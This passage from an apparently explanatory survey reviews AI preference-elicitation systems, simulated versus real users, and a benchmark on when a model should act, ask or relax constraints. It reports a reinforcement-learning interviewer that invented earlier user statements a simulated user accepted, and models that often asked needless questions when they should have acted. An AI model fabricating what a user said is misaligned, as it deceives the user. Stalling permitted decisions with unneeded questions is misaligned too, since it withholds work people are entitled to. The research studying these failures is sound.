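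The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL was not entirely fair, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language tasks while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The hidden utilities were also weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes. Asking different kinds of questions had mixed effects within GUIDE. A version that kept the same starting beliefs and search for new dimensions, but otherwise asked only for comparisons of portfolios, began with almost the same regret as the full system (0.279). For two of the investors, it ended with lower regret than the full system, whose regret began to fluctuate after about five questions.

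GUIDE may waste some questions because it tries to reduce uncertainty about the whole ranking of portfolios. Suppose portfolio A is certainly the investor's best option, but B and C could come in either order. Asking her to compare B and C would remove all the remaining uncertainty, but the question would have no expected value of information.

### Showing people what the program inferred

Two films usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, reduce this ambiguity by showing people the program's inferences and letting them edit the list. The program first has to find dimensions that people can understand:

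1. A language model looks at many pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into ten dimensions with names and descriptions. For films, these include emotional depth, action intensity and humour.
3. It compares pairs of films on each dimension, and a logit model turns the comparisons into scores.
4. The program represents each film as a list of 4,096 numbers computed from its description. For each dimension, it finds the combination of these numbers that best predicts the scores.

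The user's preferences are then ten weights, one per named dimension, instead of 4,096 weights that nobody can interpret. The program gives each person 20 pairs, some similar and some very different, and doesn't adapt them to earlier answers. After each choice, it can display three inferences, for example that the user loves emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, and others could adjust it on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

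This study used real people, 450 for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the program's accuracy at predicting choices it had not been trained on.

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
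| Adding the option to adjust inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped in both cases. On films, though, ten unnamed dimensions from a standard statistical method predicted choices about as well, so the main benefit of the names there is that people can read them. Editing helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

Letting participants keep or remove inferences about films did not improve accuracy, which fell slightly but not significantly. Yet participants clearly preferred the summary that used their edits to the one without them. People may approve of a description because they helped to write it, so approval alone is weak evidence that a program has understood them. However, the two results don't concern exactly the same model, because participants rated summaries that the program produced during the session, while the researchers measured accuracy later,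 after refitting the models with better settings.

Predicting further choices is also an incomplete test of an edit. Someone may remove "loves action films" because it is false, or because she wants to watch fewer of them. In the second case, her edit could make the predictions worse even though she wants a recommender to act on it.

Readable labels help only if they match the effect of the weights. In one of GUIDE's examples, the dimension called "risk tolerance" gives negative scores to risk and volatility. A developer who raised its weight for a bold investor would therefore favour safer portfolios, the opposite of what the label suggests.

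### What simulated users can show

The systems rest on different kinds of evidence:

| System | Who made the choices or gave the answers | What the result was checked against |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | Simulated users | The simulated user's full profile |
| GUIDE | A language model playing five investors | A hidden utility function |
| CLIPR | A language model, then 30 people | A fixed preference profile |
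| Agentic-Priors | Real people, in existing datasets | The same people's other choices |
| From Weights to Words | 899 people | The same people's other choices |

A simulated user has a known profile, so researchers can measure exactly how much of it a program recovers. They can also repeat a test thousands of times and give every method the same user. A real person has no known profile to compare against, so researchers can only test how well the program predicts her other choices, some of which she might later reverse.

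The known profile is also the main weakness of simulation. Hyk and Saisubramanian told the language model playing their users never to invent preferences outside its profile, and the simulated investors kept the same weights for all 15 questions. Neither kind of simulated user forms preferences while answering, as real people may, and neither is designed to waver on close decisions, as people did in the kidney surveys.

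A simulated user can even reward bad interviewing. When Bose and colleagues used simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the program trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. A real user would probably have objected. The main results come from simulated users who give short answers and volunteer nothing. This prevents the problem but also removes much of the benefit of conversation.

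CLIPR is the only one of the five systems whose developers tested it with both simulated users and live participants. It led GATE by 19 points on kitchen requests with simulated users. With live participants, on a related set of kitchen scenarios, it led by 14.5 points in familiar situations and two points in unfamiliar ones. Because the scenarios differed, the drop does not directly measure how much simulation exaggerates the lead. Still, a large lead with simulated users does not guarantee a large lead with real ones. The human study held the preference profile fixed across methods, so it did not test what happens when people change their minds.

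### Knowing when to stop

CAPE stops after five questions, regardless of the user's answers. CLIPR stops when the language model judges that it has enough information. GUIDE continues until its ranking of the portfolios has settled, although the best portfolio may have been clear earlier. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a criterion that depends only on the decision.

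Let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable if the users' full preferences were p. The program should act if

⋂ Γ(p) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers every p consistent with what the program has been told. In words, it should act if at least one action is acceptable under all the preferences that are still possible. If there is no such action, but every possible p allows some action, it should ask a question that separates the cases. If no action meets the constraints at all, more information about preferences is useless, and it should propose the cheapest permitted change to the constraints.

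In one of the benchmark's problems, four people, R1 to R4, are choosing one of four apartments. They want the apartment whose lowest position in anyone's ranking is as high as possible.

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| R1 | A4, A3, A1, A2 |
| R2 | A4, A2, A1, A3 |
| R3 | A1, A3, A2, A4 |
| R4 | A2, A4, A1, A3 |

Nobody ranks A1 below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice, so A1 is best. Suppose the program doesn't know whether R1 prefers A3 or A1. Either way, nobody ranks A1 below third, and A3 is still last for R2 and R4, so the program should choose A1 without asking.

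If the missing comparison is between A1 and A2 in R1's ranking, the answer could change the best choice, so the program has to ask. If R1 prefers A2, then A1 drops to fourth in that ranking while A2 is no lower than third for anyone, which makes A2 the best choice. In both versions, the program lacks one comparison between neighbouring options in the same person's ranking, so counting missing comparisons would not show whether it needs to ask.

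The criterion comes from research on elections with incomplete ballots, which Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang studied in 2005. A candidate is a possible winner if she wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a necessary winner if she wins under all of them. In the first version of the apartment problem, A1 is a necessary winner. In the second, A1 and A2 are possible winners and there is no necessary winner. When the uncertainty is about preferences, the benchmark question is in effect whether a necessary winner exists, counting ties as wins.

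Li and colleagues extend the test to cases where the program doesn't know the rule for combining preferences. With the full rankings, A4 has the best total of positions and the most first places, so a program that doesn't know which of these two rules the group uses can still pick A4. If the group might also use the original rule, which favours A1, the program should ask which rule applies.

A necessary winner has a maximum regret of zero, so the criterion is stricter than stopping rules that allow a small loss. A person who is tired of questions might accept an apartment that is nearly as good as the best one, but acting at that point would be an error on the benchmark. Applying the criterion also requires a definite set of preferences that are still possible. Weights with limits or rankings with gaps define such a set, but a transcript does so only after somebody decides which preferences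 are consistent with a phrase such as "lightly sweet".

The main test has 4,320 artificial problems about apartments, meetings, allocating objects, and matching two groups of people. The correct decision in half of them is to simply act. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.57% of the problems. It made 303 of its 321 errors in problems where it should have acted, so it was right in 86% of those and more than 99% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, making 468 of its 551 errors where it should have acted.

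The problems come in pairs, like the two versions of the apartment problem with a missing comparison. A model that asks whenever something is missing gets one problem in such a pair right and the other wrong. Astra got both right in 85.56% of pairs.

The wording of the instructions accounts for some of this apparent habit of asking too much. Li and colleagues used a separate set of 540 pairs, matching the two problems in each pair more closely so that certain superficial features could not reveal the right decision. They gave Astra each problem once with the original instructions and once with an explicit description of the answer format. The description listed the permitted decisions and the fields to fill in, including what a question or a proposed change had to contain. The table gives the share of pairs in which Astra made both decisions correctly.

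| Problems | Original instructions | Explicit format | Explicit format plus evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate set, 540 pairs | 76.67% | 98.33% | Not tested |
| Part of the main set, 1,080 pairs | 85.74% | 89.17% | 95.19% |

With the explicit format, Astra corrected 142 wrong decisions on the separate set and made only two right ones wrong. Broken syntax doesn't explain this improvement, since the scoring program could read all but one of Astra's original answers. For pairs with a missing preference, the share rose from 43.89% to 97.78%. Astra could therefore solve almost all of these problems, so its high error rate under the original instructions doesn't reflect a fixed inability to tell when a question is unnecessary.

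This effect doesn't fully explain the original finding. On the main problems, the explicit format alone raised the paired score by only 3.4 points, leaving 117 of the 1,080 pairs wrong. The two sets differ in construction, so the larger improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The benchmark supports the narrower claim that, under its original instructions, Astra and Claude often asked questions or proposed changes when they should have acted, and that how often they do so depends partly on how a designer asks for the answer.

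The last column of the table suggests a remedy. There, the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference or rule. If a model has written down A1 for both of R1's possible rankings, that list shows why it doesn't need to ask. The format may help in a similar way, because a model that has to name the comparison it needs may work out that the answer would change nothing. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but a developer can require the same list before a program asks anyone a question.
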